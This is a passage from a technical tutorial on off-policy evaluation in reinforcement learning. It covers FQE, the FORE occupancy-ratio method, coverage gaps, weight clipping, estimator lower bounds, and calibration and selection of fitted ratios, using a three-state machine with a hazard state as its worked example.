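The error more than doubles in every round and is about 1,700 times larger after ten rounds. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses exact averages.

Completeness rules this out, because the labels then always match some function in the class and the fit adds no error. A larger class is more likely to be realizable but can be further from complete, because the updates of the added functions must also stay in the class. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that adding a single function can break completeness. They also prove that realizability and coverage of the data are not enough, in general, for any method to learn accurately from a reasonable amount of data. Some further condition is needed, though not necessarily completeness.

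The trouble in the seven-state example comes from measuring errors in two different ways. In *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) explain that the FQE update shrinks errors when states are weighted by the target policy's occupancy. The regression instead weights states by how often they appear in the logs, so a fit with small error under the log weighting can still have large error under the target policy's.

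### FORE: apply the balance equation and project

FORE (fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation) repeatedly updates the ratio instead of the value. An exact step weights the logs by the current ratio w_k and moves each record one step forward under the target policy. It then multiplies the resulting distribution by γ, adds 1−γ times the starting distribution, and divides by the logged frequencies to get the next ratio. By the balance equation, the true ratio is the only one that this step leaves unchanged.

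FORE measures progress by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero only if the distributions p and q are equal. For the three-state machine, exact steps that start from equal weights give:

| Exact steps | Weighted share in hazard | KL divergence to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 0.040 |
| 3 | 11.8% | 0.0055 |
| 4 | 8.3% | 0.0003 |

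The share in hazard overshoots its true value of 8.7% at step 3, but the divergence over all state-action pairs falls every time. It always falls by at least a factor of γ, and the proof is short. Let p be the weighted distribution before the step, p_new the one after it, and d the target policy's occupancy. Write pP and dP for the distributions one step later under the target policy. Then

KL(p_new‖d) = KL((1−γ)start + γpP ‖ (1−γ)start + γdP)

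≤ (1−γ)KL(start‖start) + γKL(pP‖dP)

≤ γKL(p‖d).

The first line uses the balance equation for d. The second holds because KL divergence is jointly convex, meaning that if we mix two pairs of distributions in the same proportions, the divergence between the mixtures is at most the weighted average of the two divergences. The starting distributions are identical, so their term is zero. The last line follows from the data-processing inequality, since applying the same random transition to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them.

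With continuous states, the auditor cannot compute the exact step at every point. FORE therefore searches a class of positive ratios of the form

w_h(X) = e^{h(X)} / E_logs[e^{h(X)}],

which average 1 by construction. It picks the member with the smallest KL divergence from the exact update. Dropping the terms that do not involve h leaves the loss

L(h) = log E_logs[e^{h(X)}] − (1−γ)E_start[h(X)] − γE_logs[w_k(X)h(X⁺)].

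The loss depends on the next pair X⁺ only through a term linear in h(X⁺), so one logged next state is enough to avoid the double-sampling problem. The loss is also convex in h.

The auditor first draws a target-policy action at each logged next state and sets all weights to 1. In each round, the auditor replaces the averages in L(h) with sample averages, finds the h with the lowest loss, and sets the new weights to e^h divided by its average over the log. The function h can be linear, a set of boosted trees or a neural network. With 10,000 records, the theory requires about 180 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 1,800 at γ = 0.99, though the table suggests that far fewer can be enough.

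### Why FORE needs realizability but not completeness

An exact update may fall outside the class, so FORE has to project it back. If the set of functions h is convex, this projection never increases the KL divergence to any member of the class, so if the true ratio is a member, the projected ratio is at least as close to it as the exact update was. With unlimited data, each fitted round still multiplies the divergence by at most γ, even if the class does not contain the intermediate updates.

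The choice of divergence is essential. Van der Laan and Kallus also describe a variant that does each update by least-squares regression, which does need a form of completeness. FORC, an earlier method for fixed horizons that fits a separate ratio at each step, also needs one.

The DICE methods move the requirement to the critic class. For every candidate ratio, this class must typically contain some multiple of the imbalance that the ratio would leave.

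The seven-state example does not test FORE's advantage because FORE's ratio class happens to be complete there. The upper states are interchangeable, so every exact update stays within the class. In a second, more informative example, the state and action are each a single number with Gaussian noise, and neither the value class nor the ratio class is complete. With exact averages, each round multiplies the error by 1.22 for FQE and by 0.086 for FORE. However, the design favored FORE, since one of the three features it was given was the logarithm of the true ratio.

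If the class does not contain the true ratio, FORE converges only to within an error proportional to the smallest KL divergence between a member of the class and the truth. The constant in the proof is e^{4R}/(1−γ), where R limits how far any h in the class can be from its average. To include the true ratio of the three-state machine, R must be at least 4.9, which makes e^{4R} about 270 million. The bound is therefore too loose to use as an error bar, though it does show what the error depends on.

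FORE has several other conditions:

- The logs must cover the starting pairs and every pair that can follow a logged one under the target policy. A variant handles logs without full coverage.
- The true ratio must be positive wherever there are records, because FORE models its logarithm. A deterministic target policy violates this, since every action it never takes has a ratio of zero. The auditor can remove those records before fitting.
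- The functions h must form a convex set and stay within fixed limits. Linear functions with bounded coefficients qualify, but ordinary neural networks do not, so the proof does not cover them.
- The finite-sample guarantee assumes independent records, a separate sample of starting states and exact minimisation in each round. It also limits how much of the log can have very large or near-zero ratios.
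- For γ = 1, the proof above gives no shrinkage, and convergence requires a further assumption about how quickly the process forgets its past.

### Using the ratio to repair FQE

An auditor can also weight the regressions in FQE by the fitted ratio, so that states count according to the target policy's occupancy. In the seven-state example, the lower state then gets 79% of the weight instead of 5%, and the error multiplier per round falls from 2.103 to 0.801. After ten rounds, 11% of the original error remains.

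More generally, if the value class is convex and the weights are the exact discounted occupancy ratio, each round multiplies the error by at most √γ, even if the class is not complete. Errors in estimated weights matter only to the extent that the class is incomplete. van der Laan and Kallus tested learned weights on a version of Cartpole with 25,000 transitions per dataset. Weighting reduced the average error in the estimated reward from 6.000 to 5.148 and helped in 44 of 50 datasets. The gain was modest, but plain FQE did not diverge on this task, and the behaviour and target policies were fairly similar.

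The repaired FQE gives an audit a second estimate of the time in hazard, but the two estimates are not independent because both rely on the same fitted ratio.

### Choosing an estimator

When there are few states and actions, counting transitions is the best choice because it needs no function class or tuning. For larger problems, an auditor can still group the states coarsely and count transitions to get a rough figure to compare with a fitted ratio.

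When counting is impractical and γ is below 1, FORE has the strongest theoretical case. It uses one convex loss, keeps the weights positive, and requires a good class for only one function. But it dates from July 2026, and the evidence for it so far comes from small artificial problems designed by its inventors. An established DICE method is therefore worth running alongside it, preferably the regularised Lagrangian in the form Yang and colleagues recommend. A disagreement between the two means at least one is wrong, though both could make the same error, especially if they use the same features.

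SR-DICE suits images and other inputs for which deep networks already predict values well. The auditor should check that the features separate the states that matter and, for the behaviour policy, compare the predicted hazard visits with those recorded in the logs.

AVG-DICE is reasonable for short runs, or when the target policy is close to the behaviour policy. The auditor can check this before fitting anything by multiplying the average squared action ratio by γ². If the result is well above 1 and the runs are long, another method is safer.

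For long-run averages, where γ = 1, GenDICE, GradientDICE and the regularised Lagrangian remain the natural options. The sums of features in SR-DICE and ν in DualDICE both diverge at γ = 1, and AVG-DICE is defined only for γ below 1.

Estimators without a critic still need tuning. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) points out that ratio estimation generally offers neither observed labels nor a standard loss to compute on held-out data. AVG-DICE is an exception because its products of action ratios are observed labels, but over long runs they are too noisy to be of much use.

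## When the logs do not cover where the new policy goes

The estimators described so far assume that the logs cover the state-action pairs the target policy visits. This assumption can fail in two ways. Coverage is thin when some of these pairs appear only rarely in the logs. The logs still provide an estimate, but it relies on few records, and more logs from the same behaviour policy would improve it. If the behaviour policy never produces a pair, coverage is absent and more data from that policy will not help.

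An auditor cannot always tell from a single log which of these has happened. A pair missing from 1,000 independent records could still have a true frequency of up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Fast actions in hazard make up 0.15% of the three-state machine's logs, and about 23% of logs with 1,000 records would contain none. Knowing how the old decisions were made is often a better guide. If a rule forbade fast running in some state, the logs have no coverage of fast running there. If the old system chose among all actions at random, coverage is at worst thin in the states it visited.

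### Thin coverage

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 independent records, drawn in proportion to the behaviour policy's occupancy, and knows that the ratio for hazard is exactly 11.8. About 7 of the records are in hazard, and each adds 1.18 percentage points to the estimated hazard share. The true share is 8.7%, and the standard error is

11.8 × √(0.0074 × 0.9926 / 1,000) = 3.2 percentage points.

About one such log in sixteen has three or fewer hazard records, giving an estimate of 3.5% or less. Cutting the standard error to half a percentage point would take about 41,000 records. A real audit is usually less accurate, because its records are correlated and the ratio is estimated.

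The chi-squared mismatch summarises this problem in one number:

Ψ = Σ d² / q,

where d is the target policy's occupancy of a pair, q is the pair's frequency in the logs, and the sum runs over all pairs. It equals the second moment of the occupancy ratio, which is 7.3 for the three-state machine. Its smallest value is 1, which it reaches only when the logs match the target policy's occupancy exactly. Li and colleagues derive a bound on the mean squared error that is proportional to Ψ/n for n logged runs.

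If the records are independent and the ratio w is known, the variance of the weighted average of g is at most the logged average of w²g², divided by n. When g lies between −1 and 1, the variance is at most Ψ/n. With 1,000 records from the three-state machine, the standard error is at most 8.5 points for any such g, or 4.7 points if g depends only on the state.

The terms of the sum show which states the error comes from. Subtracting d² from a state's term and dividing the result by n gives the squared standard error of that state's estimated share.

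| State | Target occupancy d | Log frequency q | d²/q | Standard error with 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.1% | 91.1% | 0.49 | 0.7 points |
| Degraded | 24.2% | 8.2% | 0.71 | 2.6 points |
| Hazard | 8.7% | 0.74% | 1.03 | 3.2 points |

Each term grows without limit as q approaches zero. If hazard were ten times rarer in the logs and the target policy's occupancy stayed the same, hazard's term would be 10.3 and the standard error would be about 10 points, which is larger than the share being estimated.

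In practice, the auditor computes Ψ from fitted weights on logged records, so a pair with no records adds nothing. The computed mismatch can therefore be small even when the true mismatch is infinite. The effective sample size, a related check, has the same weakness.

### Clipping the weights

A common remedy for thin coverage is clipping, which replaces every weight above a cap τ with τ. This limits the influence of any single record but introduces a bias, because the clipped records count for less than they should. For estimates of the share of time spent in hazard, the bias is always downward, so a safety audit that uses clipping tends to understate the risk.

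The table gives the estimated hazard share's root-mean-square error, which combines bias and chance variation. As before, the ratio is known and the records are independent.

| Records | No cap | Cap of 10 | Cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1 points | 8.7 points | 6.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 3.0 points | 5.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 points | 1.6 points | 5.0 points |

With 100 records, the cap of 5 removes a third of the error. But it lowers the average estimate from 8.7% to 3.7%, and more data cannot correct that. A sensible cap is therefore higher for a larger log. The gains here are modest even at the best cap, so clipping is mainly useful when a few weights are extreme.

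Weights become extreme when the state has no upper limit. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) gives the example of a queue. In a standard model, the share of time with k customers present is (1−u)u^k, where u is the fraction of time the server is busy. Suppose the server is busy 50% of the time in the logs, and the new policy brings in more customers. Every queue length has a positive probability in the logs, but the weight grows without limit as the queue gets longer. The mismatch Ψ is 1.14 if the new policy keeps the server busy 60% of the time, 9 at 70%, and infinite above about 71%.

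Mehrabi and Wager describe such cases by how quickly large ratios become rare. They assume that the chance of a logged record having a ratio above y falls at least as fast as 1/y^(1+δ). If δ is above 1, Ψ is finite. In the queue whose server is busy 80% of the time, δ is about 0.47.

Their estimator clips the weights inside the doubly robust formula, which combines an estimate of Q with the weighted records:

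(1−γ) E_start[Q] + E_logs[min(w, τ) ρ (r + γQ(X⁺) − Q(X))].

Here w is the state ratio, ρ is the action ratio, r is the reward, and Q(X⁺) is averaged over the target policy's actions at the next state. The first term is the usual estimate from Q, and the second uses the logs to correct its errors. If Q is exact, the correction averages zero whatever the weights are, so clipping does no harm. If Q is wrong, clipping leaves some of its error uncorrected in the states with the largest ratios.

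The best cap balances bias against variance. For δ below 1 and a log of T steps, the bound on the variance grows with the cap as τ^(1−δ)/T, while the bound on the squared bias shrinks as τ^(−2δ). Setting τ = T^(1/(1+δ)) makes the two equal and gives a mean squared error of order T^(−2δ/(1+δ)). For the queue with δ = 0.47, halving the root-mean-square error takes about 8.6 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate. For δ above 1, the error shrinks at the usual rate as long as the cap grows at least as fast as √T. In both cases, the bound also includes the squared product of the errors in Q and in the ratio.

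Auditors rarely know δ, but for long-run averages Mehrabi and Wager derive a minimum value from the largest action ratio, C, and how quickly the effect of the starting point fades. They measure the fading by the factor e^(1/t₀) by which each step shrinks the difference between any two distributions over states. Then δ is at least 1/(t₀ log C). This guarantees a δ above 1 only if the shrinking factor exceeds C, which is demanding when C is 4, as in the three-state machine. An earlier lower bound by Hu and Wager shows that no estimator can achieve a faster rate across all processes that meet these two conditions.

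Mehrabi and Wager tested clipping on a chain of 20 states and on a simulated queue. In the queue, the behaviour policy chose the action that attracts more customers 10% of the time, and the target policy always chose it. Clipping reduced the error in both tests, for logs of 500 to 62,500 steps on the chain and 10,000 to 40,000 in the queue. But both tests favour the method, because they used the exact ratio and estimated Q from 20,000 simulated runs for each starting state and action, which an auditor could not run. With a poor Q and an estimated ratio, the same cap could leave a much larger bias.

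### Absent coverage

In a variant of the example, the operators still run a normal machine fast 20% of the time but always run a degraded one cautiously. The logs then contain no fast actions in the degraded state, so they contain no visits to the hazard state either. The target policy is unchanged and would still spend 8.7% of its time in the hazard state.

Any method that only reweights the logs now gives a hazard share of exactly 0%, because the logs contain no hazard records to weight. Every resample of the log would also give 0%, so a standard error computed from the data would be zero. When coverage is thin rather than absent, there are usually at least a few heavily weighted records that the auditor can take as a warning.

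FQE or a simulator may give a different answer, but any answer for the missing pair comes from an assumption. The algorithm of Li and colleagues, which plans new trials to fill gaps in old logs, provisionally treats an unobserved pair as equally likely to lead to any state. In the changed example, this assumption would give a hazard share of 10.8%. That is close to the truth only by luck, because the assumption would also give 10.8% if running a degraded machine fast always led to hazard, or never did.

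### Counting time until the first uncovered pair

Van der Laan and Kallus extend FORE to logs with gaps in coverage by changing the quantity it estimates. Coverage-stopped FORE estimates the target policy's occupancy only until the policy reaches its first uncovered pair. It does not count later visits to covered pairs, because the logs have no data on where the system goes after an uncovered one.

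Let T be the step at which a run reaches its first uncovered pair. The retained share of discounted time is

m = 1 − E[γ^T],

with γ^T counted as zero for runs that never reach one. The remaining share, 1−m, is time about which the method makes no claim. If g always lies between a and b, the true average of g lies between the stopped average plus a(1−m) and the stopped average plus b(1−m).

In the changed example, the target policy first runs a degraded machine fast after 3.4 steps on average. The retained share is 27%, made up of 25% in normal and 2% in degraded with the cautious action. None of it is in hazard, so the bounds on the hazard share are 0 and 73%. They contain the true 8.7% but are too wide to help anyone decide whether to deploy the policy. A longer horizon makes them wider, because the retained share falls to only 3.3% with γ = 0.99.

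Knowledge from outside the logs can narrow the bounds considerably. The machine is still in the degraded state at the first uncovered step, so that step cannot be hazard time, which lowers the upper bound to 66%. Suppose engineers also know that a fast action in the degraded state leads either to hazard or back to normal, and that hazard always leads back to normal. In the worst case, the fast action always leads to hazard, so the hazard share is at most 16%.

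Van der Laan and Kallus apply the idea to continuous states by training a classifier in each round of FORE to separate logged pairs from starting pairs and from the pairs that the target policy would reach next. If the target policy reaches a region with no logged pairs, the classifier rejects that region and the method drops the region's weight. The method also caps the updated ratio. It then fits the ratio to the remaining weight, without forcing the weights to average 1. The average weight after the last round is the estimate of m.

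The cap has to be chosen carefully, because clipping in one round also removes the time that would have followed in later rounds. In the original three-state machine, where coverage is complete, a cap of 20 affects only fast actions in hazard, yet it would reduce the retained share to 75% and the estimated hazard share to 4.3%. A low retained share can therefore result from clipping alone, so the auditor should check whether a higher cap raises it.

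The extension also weakens FORE's main advantage. The ratio class still doesn't have to be complete, but in every round the classifier must be able to approximate the correct rule for accepting and rejecting pairs. Van der Laan and Kallus compare this condition to completeness.

Their experiment has eight contexts and two stages, initial and recurring. The behaviour policy takes the target policy's action 25% of the time in covered contexts and never in uncovered ones. They varied the fraction of covered contexts from none to all and placed the coverage gap in either stage, with 30 repetitions of each combination. They compared the method with standard FORE, both unclipped and clipped at 20 after fitting. The ratio error is the average absolute difference between the fitted weights and the correct coverage-stopped weights. The last column gives the average error over four reward functions.

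| Method | Median ratio error, 2,000 records | Median ratio error, 10,000 records | Median error in average reward, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-stopped FORE | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| Standard FORE | 1.319 | 1.154 | 0.315 |
| Standard FORE, clipped | 0.772 | 0.626 | 0.124 |

Coverage-stopped FORE had the lowest ratio error in every run with a coverage gap. With 2,000 records, standard FORE's ratio error exceeded one million in 65 of 300 runs. When coverage was complete, the two versions were about equally accurate, with median errors of 0.054 and 0.050 at 10,000 records.

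The comparison is somewhat unfair to standard FORE, which does not try to estimate the quantity used for scoring. The comparison does show that clipping after fitting cannot replace removing unsupported time. The gaps in the logs were unusually clear, since the correct ratio was 4 in every retained pair and all other pairs for the target action were missing. Coverage in real logs often declines gradually, and the experiment provides little evidence about how well the classifier would work on such logs.

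### Target policies with little randomness

A policy that nearly always takes the same action in a given state can be hard to evaluate, because few logged actions may match it. But determinism alone is not a problem when there are few actions and the old policy chose among them at random. Jiang and Xie give a one-state example in which half of the records are still useful.

Continuous actions are much harder. Suppose the logged actions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the target policy's actions have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. The second moment of the action ratio is then 7.1. For a robot arm with seven such joints, all independent, it is 7.1 to the seventh power, or about 900,000. If the target policy is deterministic, the probability that a logged action exactly matches the target policy's is zero, so the logs don't cover the target policy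 in any state.

The same difficulty arises when the behaviour policy has little randomness. Jiang and Xie note that the action ratio can then be infinite. An operator who follows a fixed rule may record years of data without ever trying the alternative.

An auditor can treat similar actions as equivalent, but this assumes that they have similar effects. FQE relies on a comparable assumption when it estimates Q for an action that falls between logged actions. Van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge that for near-deterministic target policies, estimating the occupancy ratio may be at least as hard as learning Q.

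### What no method can do

Some of these difficulties are limits on every possible estimator. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound for systems in which every history is its own state. In their setting, the only reward comes at the end of the run. Let V_t be the reward that the target policy would expect given the history up to step t, and let W_{t−1} be the product of the action ratios before that step. The variance of any unbiased estimate from n runs is at least

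(1/n) Σ_t E_logs[W_{t−1}² × Var(V_t | history before step t)].

The squared products of action ratios make the bound grow rapidly with the length of the run. Estimating Q perfectly does not prevent this growth, because the doubly robust estimator with an exact Q has variance equal to the bound. The remaining variance comes from randomness in the transitions.

For the original three-state machine, the formula shows how much the Markov assumption reduces the error. With 1,000 runs, counting transitions estimates the share in hazard at step 10 with a standard error of 2.6 points, because it merges histories that end in the same state. If every history counted as a separate state, no unbiased estimate could have a standard error below about 320 points. Jiang and Li caution that every assumption made during evaluation makes the estimate less credible, but a long-run audit would often be impossible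 without the Markov assumption.

Merging histories does not guarantee success when there are very many states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves that realizability and coverage are not enough by constructing two systems that are hard to tell apart. In both systems, the action of interest leads from the start to a random member of a hidden subset of intermediate states. States in this subset lead either to a good final state or to a worthless one. Intermediate states outside the subset lead either to a third final state or to the worthless one. No policy can reach the intermediate states outside the subset, but the logs sample all intermediate states equally often.

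| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate states in the hidden subset | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the good final state from inside the subset | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the third final state from outside the subset | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Logged intermediate records that lead to the good state | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Logged intermediate records that lead to the third state | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Target policy's time in the good state, γ = 0.9 | 20.3% | 40.5% |

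The target policy spends twice as much time in the good state in system B as in system A, but the overall frequencies in the logs are identical. To tell the systems apart, an auditor has to find the same intermediate state in several records and work out which states belong together. The proof shows that the number of records any method needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. With continuous measurements, no fixed number of records is enough.

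The logs in this example meet a strong coverage condition, since no policy reaches any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as the logs contain it. The class of value functions has only two members, one of which is correct. The difficulty comes from extra records of unreachable states, which the paper calls over-coverage. The proof is about choosing a policy, but the construction extends to evaluating one. In a related result for logs produced entirely by real policies, the required number of records grows either as a power of the number of states or exponentially with the coverage constant or the effective horizon.

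Methods that fit an occupancy ratio escape this result, and need much less data, only if the auditor already knows enough about where the policy might go to choose a small class of ratios. Their guarantees also assume that the class contains the true ratio, so in the example it would need a separate ratio for every possible hidden subset. With 1,000 intermediate states, there are about 10^299 subsets of half the states. The data requirement grows with the logarithm of the size of the class, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

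## Checking, tuning and reporting an estimate

Fitting an occupancy ratio involves choosing many settings, such as the features, the network size, the strength of each penalty and when to stop training. An auditor can't choose the combination with the lowest error on held-out records, as they would in ordinary regression, because no record contains the true ratio.

Training losses are poor measures of an estimate's accuracy. A min–max loss depends on its critic, and the loss in FORE depends on the weights from the previous round, so losses from separate fits are not comparable. An auditor therefore has to check conditions that the true ratio must satisfy, although wrong weights can also satisfy many of them.

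### Checking a fitted ratio

The auditor should first divide the logs into separate parts for fitting, for choosing among fits and for the final estimate. Each run should stay within one part, because neighbouring steps of a run resemble each other.

The table compares two sets of weights for the three-state machine, the true ratio and the action ratios alone (4 and 1/4).

| | True ratio | Action-only weights |
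|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted time in hazard | 8.7% | 0.74% |
| Weighted, discounted arrivals in hazard | 8.7% | 2.95% |
| Largest weight | 47.2 | 4 |
| Effective sample size, as a share of the records | 14% | 31% |

The average should be 1 because the target policy's shares of time add up to 1. FORE and the regularised Lagrangian enforce this on the fitting data, so only the held-out average is informative. Even the true ratio's average varies by chance, with a standard error of 0.08 for 1,000 independent records. The check misses any error that moves weight from one state to another, and the action-only weights pass it exactly. (In coverage-stopped FORE, the average is the retained share instead.)

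Balance on held-out records is the only check in the table that the action-only weights fail. The test functions should mark the hazard, the states that lead to it, and each important action in those states. Fixing the list in advance is best because, on average, one in 20 tests at the 5% level will fail by chance.

These tests need a lot of data. With 1,000 independent held-out records, the action-only weights have a hazard violation of 2.2 percentage points with a standard error of 1.1, which is borderline. With 10,000 records, the violation is six standard errors from zero. The test is noisier for the true ratio because its weights are larger. With 1,000 records, its violation has a standard error of 6.5 points, so a large violation alone does not prove that a ratio is wrong.

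A balance test can also miss a lack of coverage. In the variant where operators never run a degraded machine fast, the hazard test passes because both sides are zero. Testing with a function that marks fast actions in the degraded state would reveal the gap, because the target policy would choose that action after many logged transitions, but no logged record contains it.

The auditor should then check the records with the largest weights for sensor faults, duplicates or a single unusual run. In the example, fast actions in hazard carry 80% of the weight behind the hazard estimate, but a log of 1,000 records contains only one or two of them. Since the question concerns states alone, the auditor can divide out the action ratio and spread the weight over about seven hazard records. Leaving out one run at a time shows whether the answer depends on any single run. If many weights equal the cap,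 the cap may be determining the answer. These checks don't reveal weights that are too small, and the action-only weights look harmless here.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size summarises how unevenly the weights are spread:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size equals the number of records if all weights are equal. For the true ratio in the example, 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 448 with weights for states and about 138 with weights for state-action pairs.

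A low effective sample size is a warning sign, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. The action-only weights have a higher effective sample size than the true ratio, and leaving the log unweighted gives 100%. The formula also doesn't account for correlation within runs.

The figure of 448 also does not apply equally to every question. Treating it as 448 ordinary observations would give a standard error of 1.3 points for the hazard share, but the actual standard error is 3.2 points because only about seven records are in hazard. An auditor should therefore also report how many records and how many separate runs contribute to each answer.

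### Agreement between unlike estimators

The auditor can compare the weighted estimate with those from FQE, a simulator, or counts of transitions between grouped states. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share features, as it is with two ratio estimators. All of the estimates would also share the bias from an unrecorded cause of the logged actions.

Where possible, the auditor should also test the whole procedure on a policy whose time in each state is already known. If the logs pool several policies, one of them can serve as the target, and the estimate can be compared with that policy's own runs. If there is only one behaviour policy, the auditor can use it as the target. All the weights should then be close to 1, provided the starting states and discounting match. This second test finds programming errors but shows little about accuracy under a different policy.

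### Isotonic Bellman calibration

A fitted ratio may rank the records correctly but get the sizes of the weights wrong. Van der Laan and Kallus developed isotonic (order-preserving) Bellman calibration to correct the sizes.

Their definition uses the exact step from FORE, which applies the balance equation once to the current weights. Weights are calibrated if, among all pairs with the same fitted weight, the updated weights average to that weight. Equivalently, the balance equation holds for every test function that depends only on the fitted weight.

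The procedure starts from a fitted ratio, whose values serve as scores:

1. Score every logged pair, every pair that would follow one under the target policy, and every starting pair. Set all weights to 1.
2. Sort the logged pairs by score into cells. For each cell, compute a, its share of the logged pairs, and b, which is 1−γ times its share of starting pairs plus γ times its weighted share of following pairs.
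3. Give each cell the weight b/a. Where a higher-scoring cell gets a lower weight than its neighbour, merge the two and recompute, until the weights never decrease with the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new weights until they stop changing.

This is FORE restricted to nondecreasing functions of one number, and its only setting is the stopping rule. Suppose the fitted ratio in the three-state machine is proportional to the square root of the true one. After the weights are rescaled to average 1, the large ones are too small, and the estimated hazard share is 2.7% instead of 8.7%. The weights are still in the right order, so with unlimited data calibration would restore their true values and the correct share.

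Van der Laan and Kallus prove that the error of any weights w′ satisfies

E_logs|w′ − w| ≤ (calibration error + refinement error) / (1−γ).

The left side bounds the error in the average of every g between −1 and 1. The refinement error is the distance from the true ratio w to the closest function of the fitted weights, so it measures the error that no function of those weights can remove. With N independent transitions and N starting pairs, the calibration error after the procedure shrinks at a rate of about N^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors and the change in the last round. The proof also requires the logs to cover the starting and following pairs, and the fitted weights to stay within a slowly growing limit.

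Calibration cannot fix a large refinement error. The action-only weights are already perfectly calibrated because the target policy takes fast actions 80% of the time in every state, so calibration would leave both the weights and the 0.74% hazard share unchanged. Equal weights, which leave the log as it is, are also perfectly calibrated.

Van der Laan and Kallus tested calibration with four estimators on twelve pairs of datasets and policies for simulated robots, and on a version of Cartpole. In these tests, NeuralDICE is a neural-network version of the regularised Lagrangian. The table gives the mean error in the average reward before and after calibration.

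| Estimator | Robots, before | Robots, after | Cartpole, before | Cartpole, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORE | 0.465 | 1.03 | 0.123 | 0.133 |
| DualDICE | 1.90 | 0.495 | 0.212 | 0.124 |
| Minimax weight learning | 0.685 | 0.579 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| NeuralDICE | 8.91 | 0.741 | 0.186 | 0.057 |

Calibration reduced the error on the robot tasks from 2.99 to 0.71, averaged over the estimators. One dataset, from an expert policy for a running robot, accounts for 56% of the total error before calibration. Without that dataset, calibration reduced the average error from 1.43 to 0.76.

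Calibration made FORE worse on both benchmarks, even though its measured calibration error on the robot tasks fell from 63.9 to 0.24. An estimate can therefore get worse even as its balance on one set of test functions improves. The effect also depended on the effective sample size before calibration. On the robot tasks, calibration reduced the estimate's error by 81% when the effective sample size was at least half of the records and by 75% when it was between a tenth and a half, but raised the error by 17% when it was below a tenth. Calibration is therefore best treated as one more candidate fit, mainly for a DICE estimator with moderate weights.

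### Choosing among fitted candidates

An auditor who has fitted several ratios still has to choose one. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, use the candidates themselves as critics. For candidates w_a and w_b, the test function is f = log(w_a/w_b), and the score of w_a against w_b on held-out data is

|Δ(w_a, f)| − ¼(1−γ) E_logs[(√w_a − √w_b)²],

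where Δ is the violation of the balance equation. The auditor selects the candidate whose worst score against any rival is lowest. This takes only averages, with no further training.

The logarithm ensures that, if w_b is the true ratio, the violation of w_a is at least 1−γ times the KL divergence of its weighted distribution from the true distribution. Wrong weights therefore always produce a violation when the true ratio is among their rivals. The true ratio has no violation against any rival. The subtracted term limits the influence of very poor rivals, which matters when no candidate is exactly right.

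In the three-state machine, the action-only weights score 0.40 against the true ratio. The true ratio's worst score is 0, so the tournament selects it. If the only candidates are the action-only weights and the unweighted log, the action-only weights score a perfect 0 and the tournament selects them, because the test function then depends only on the action. The tournament therefore ranks the candidates but doesn't show that the top one is good enough.

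With enough held-out data, the selected ratio's error is at most C/(1−γ) times that of the best candidate, where C is a constant. Van der Laan and colleagues measure this error by the Hellinger distance, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the square roots of two ratios. Before the tournament, they recommend removing candidates whose effective sample size is below 1% or 5% of the number of records.

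They tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in 18 cases where they could work out the true ratio. They compared it with a rival tournament that they had adapted to ratios. In all three sets of candidates, the new method selected ratios with a lower Hellinger distance, for instance 0.516 against 0.548 among DualDICE fits. But better ratios did not reliably lead to better estimates of total reward. When they used the selected ratios, untempered, to help choose a Q-function on another set of Hopper tasks, the average error was 5.50 with the new method and 3.32 with the rival.

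Giving the tournament more candidates did not help either. The error in average reward was 0.267 when it chose among DualDICE fits, 0.313 when it chose among FORE fits and 0.411 when it could choose from both. FORE may have done worse partly because the target policies were deterministic, which makes some ratios zero and violates FORE's positivity condition.

Selecting a Q-function raises a similar problem. The obvious loss, the squared difference between Q and the observed reward plus the discounted next value, has the double-sampling bias. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) introduced LSTD-Tournament, which multiplies each candidate's one-step differences by each rival Q and averages the products. It selects the candidate whose largest average, in absolute value, is smallest. Van der Laan and colleagues use the differences between candidate Q-functions as critics and subtract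 a penalty. On the main Hopper tasks, the average error in total reward was 1.78 for their method, 2.46 for the basic LSTD-Tournament and 6.75 for the squared-difference loss.

Selection can't make an audit accurate when every candidate is poor. No selector did well on a harder benchmark of 220 combinations of robot, dataset and target policy. Errors averaged about 60% of the gap between the best and worst policies for the two tournaments, and 73% for the squared difference.

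Van der Laan and colleagues also temper the weights they use to select a Q-function, raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling. With T = 5, a weight of 47 becomes about 2 before rescaling. Across five groups of tasks, the average error was about 50% higher without tempering than with T = 5. Tempering is unsuitable for the occupancy estimate itself, because T = 2 produces exactly the square-root distortion described above.

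### The doubly robust estimate

The doubly robust formula, which Mehrabi and Wager used with clipped weights, combines a fitted ratio ŵ with a fitted Q-function Q̂. For a quantity g, such as the hazard marker, the version without clipping is

(1−γ)E_start[Q̂(X)] + E_logs[ŵ(X){g(X) + γQ̂(X⁺) − Q̂(X)}].

The second term corrects the answer from Q̂. The combined answer of Yang and colleagues has the same form.

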